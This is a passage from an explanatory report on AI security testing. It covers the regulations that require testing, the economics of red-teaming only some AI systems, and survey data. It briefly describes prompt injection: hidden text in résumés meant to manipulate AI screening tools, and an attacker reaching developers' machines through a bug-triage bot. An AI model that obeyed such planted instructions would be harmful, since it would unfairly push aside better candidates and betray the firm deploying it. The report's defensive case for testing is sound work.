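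- **Personal data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK largely kept, requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, as appropriate to the risk. This covers a tool that reads CVs, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a penetration test.
- **Finance.** Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, all but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The law's examples of suitable tests include penetration tests, but also scans and questionnaires. Firms that regulators select must undergo a more realistic attack at least every three years. New York's financial regulator requires annual penetration tests from most of the firms it supervises.
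- **Card payments.** The payment card industry's security standard requires yearly penetration tests, and further ones after significant changes, of the systems that handle card data. It binds firms through contracts, not legislation. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 34% of businesses said they followed it.

A bank could meet these duties with a conventional test that never sends its AI assistant a hostile prompt. The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must cover manipulated training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The Act also requires testing before such a system goes on the market.

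Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They also fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An employer that buys a CV-scoring tool must use it as instructed and monitor it, but the supplier has the main duty to test it. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. This duty already applies, but it also falls on the companies that develop them.

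Most office assistants, coding tools and support chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, so much of a typical firm's AI will fall outside the postponed rules. The rules may still affect testing before they apply. Kiteworks found more red teaming among organisations that the Act affects, although this may be because those organisations are larger. Better evidence will come in 2028, when researchers can see whether testing of recruitment tools has risen faster than testing of similar tools that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

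### When partial coverage makes sense

A firm that tests 20% of its AI systems may be making a sensible choice. Suppose it runs two agents that make payments and eight chatbots that answer questions from public documents. Each test costs $20,000 and halves the expected losses from attacks on that system over the next year. Without testing, those losses are $200,000 for a payment agent and $4,000 for a chatbot, so a test saves more than it costs only for the payment agents.

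testing both agents: costs $40,000, prevents $200,000 of expected losses

testing all eight chatbots: costs $160,000, prevents $16,000 of expected losses

Testing only the two agents costs the firm a fifth as much as testing everything and prevents 93% of the losses that full testing would prevent, but HackerOne would still place the firm in the coverage gap.

There are signs that firms do reason like this. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. DSIT asked firms without specific AI security practices why they had none. Some said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive (14%), didn't use it widely enough (11%), or already covered it with general security practices (10%). Another 14% hadn't considered the matter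 or didn't know enough about it. Only about 140 firms answered, but deliberate reasons were at least as common as ignorance.

A supplier's test can also make a customer's own test unnecessary. If a supplier with 1,000 customers spends $100,000 on a thorough test, the cost is $100 per customer. If each customer paid $20,000 to test the same product, together they would spend $20 million, mostly to find the same flaws.

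But the supplier can't test what each customer connects to the product. An assistant that is safe with public documents may reveal salaries once a customer gives it access to personnel files. Testing would be efficient if the supplier tested the shared product and published the results, and each customer tested its own data and permissions. Most suppliers publish too little for this to work, so customers that rely on a supplier's testing often don't know whether it was done.

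Choosing what to test by risk also requires knowing the risks. About half of Pentera's respondents named poor visibility as a main barrier, and a firm can't rank systems it doesn't know it has. Grosse and colleagues found nothing in their data that predicted which organisations had been exposed to threats, so a firm that thinks it is an unlikely target may be wrong. The ranking can also go out of date when a firm connects a harmless system to new tools. Even minor systems can be used to do serious damage, as when an attacker reached thousands of developers' machines through the bot Cline used to sort bug reports.

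Some current security priorities don't seem to match the risks. In O'Reilly's 2026 survey, only 11% of security professionals were worried about prompt injection. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks that is too low and, as Markovic reports, points to research in which about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to manipulate AI. At that rate, a company that receives 5,000 applications a year would get about 50 of these. Most might have no effect, but a company that hasn't tested its résumé-screening tool has no good way to tell.

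A firm that chooses not to test an AI system before deploying it should be able to say who accepted the risk and why. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 30% of respondents named undefined risk acceptance as a major barrier to fixing flaws before deployment. Without a stated rule for accepting risk, nobody can tell whether the firm decided not to test a system or forgot to.

Finally, security failures can also harm people outside the firm. If a hidden instruction moves one candidate to the top of the list, the employer may hire someone slightly worse, while a better candidate loses the job and never learns why. An employer that considers only its own losses could rationally leave the tool untested, even if the harm to applicants would easily justify the cost of a test.
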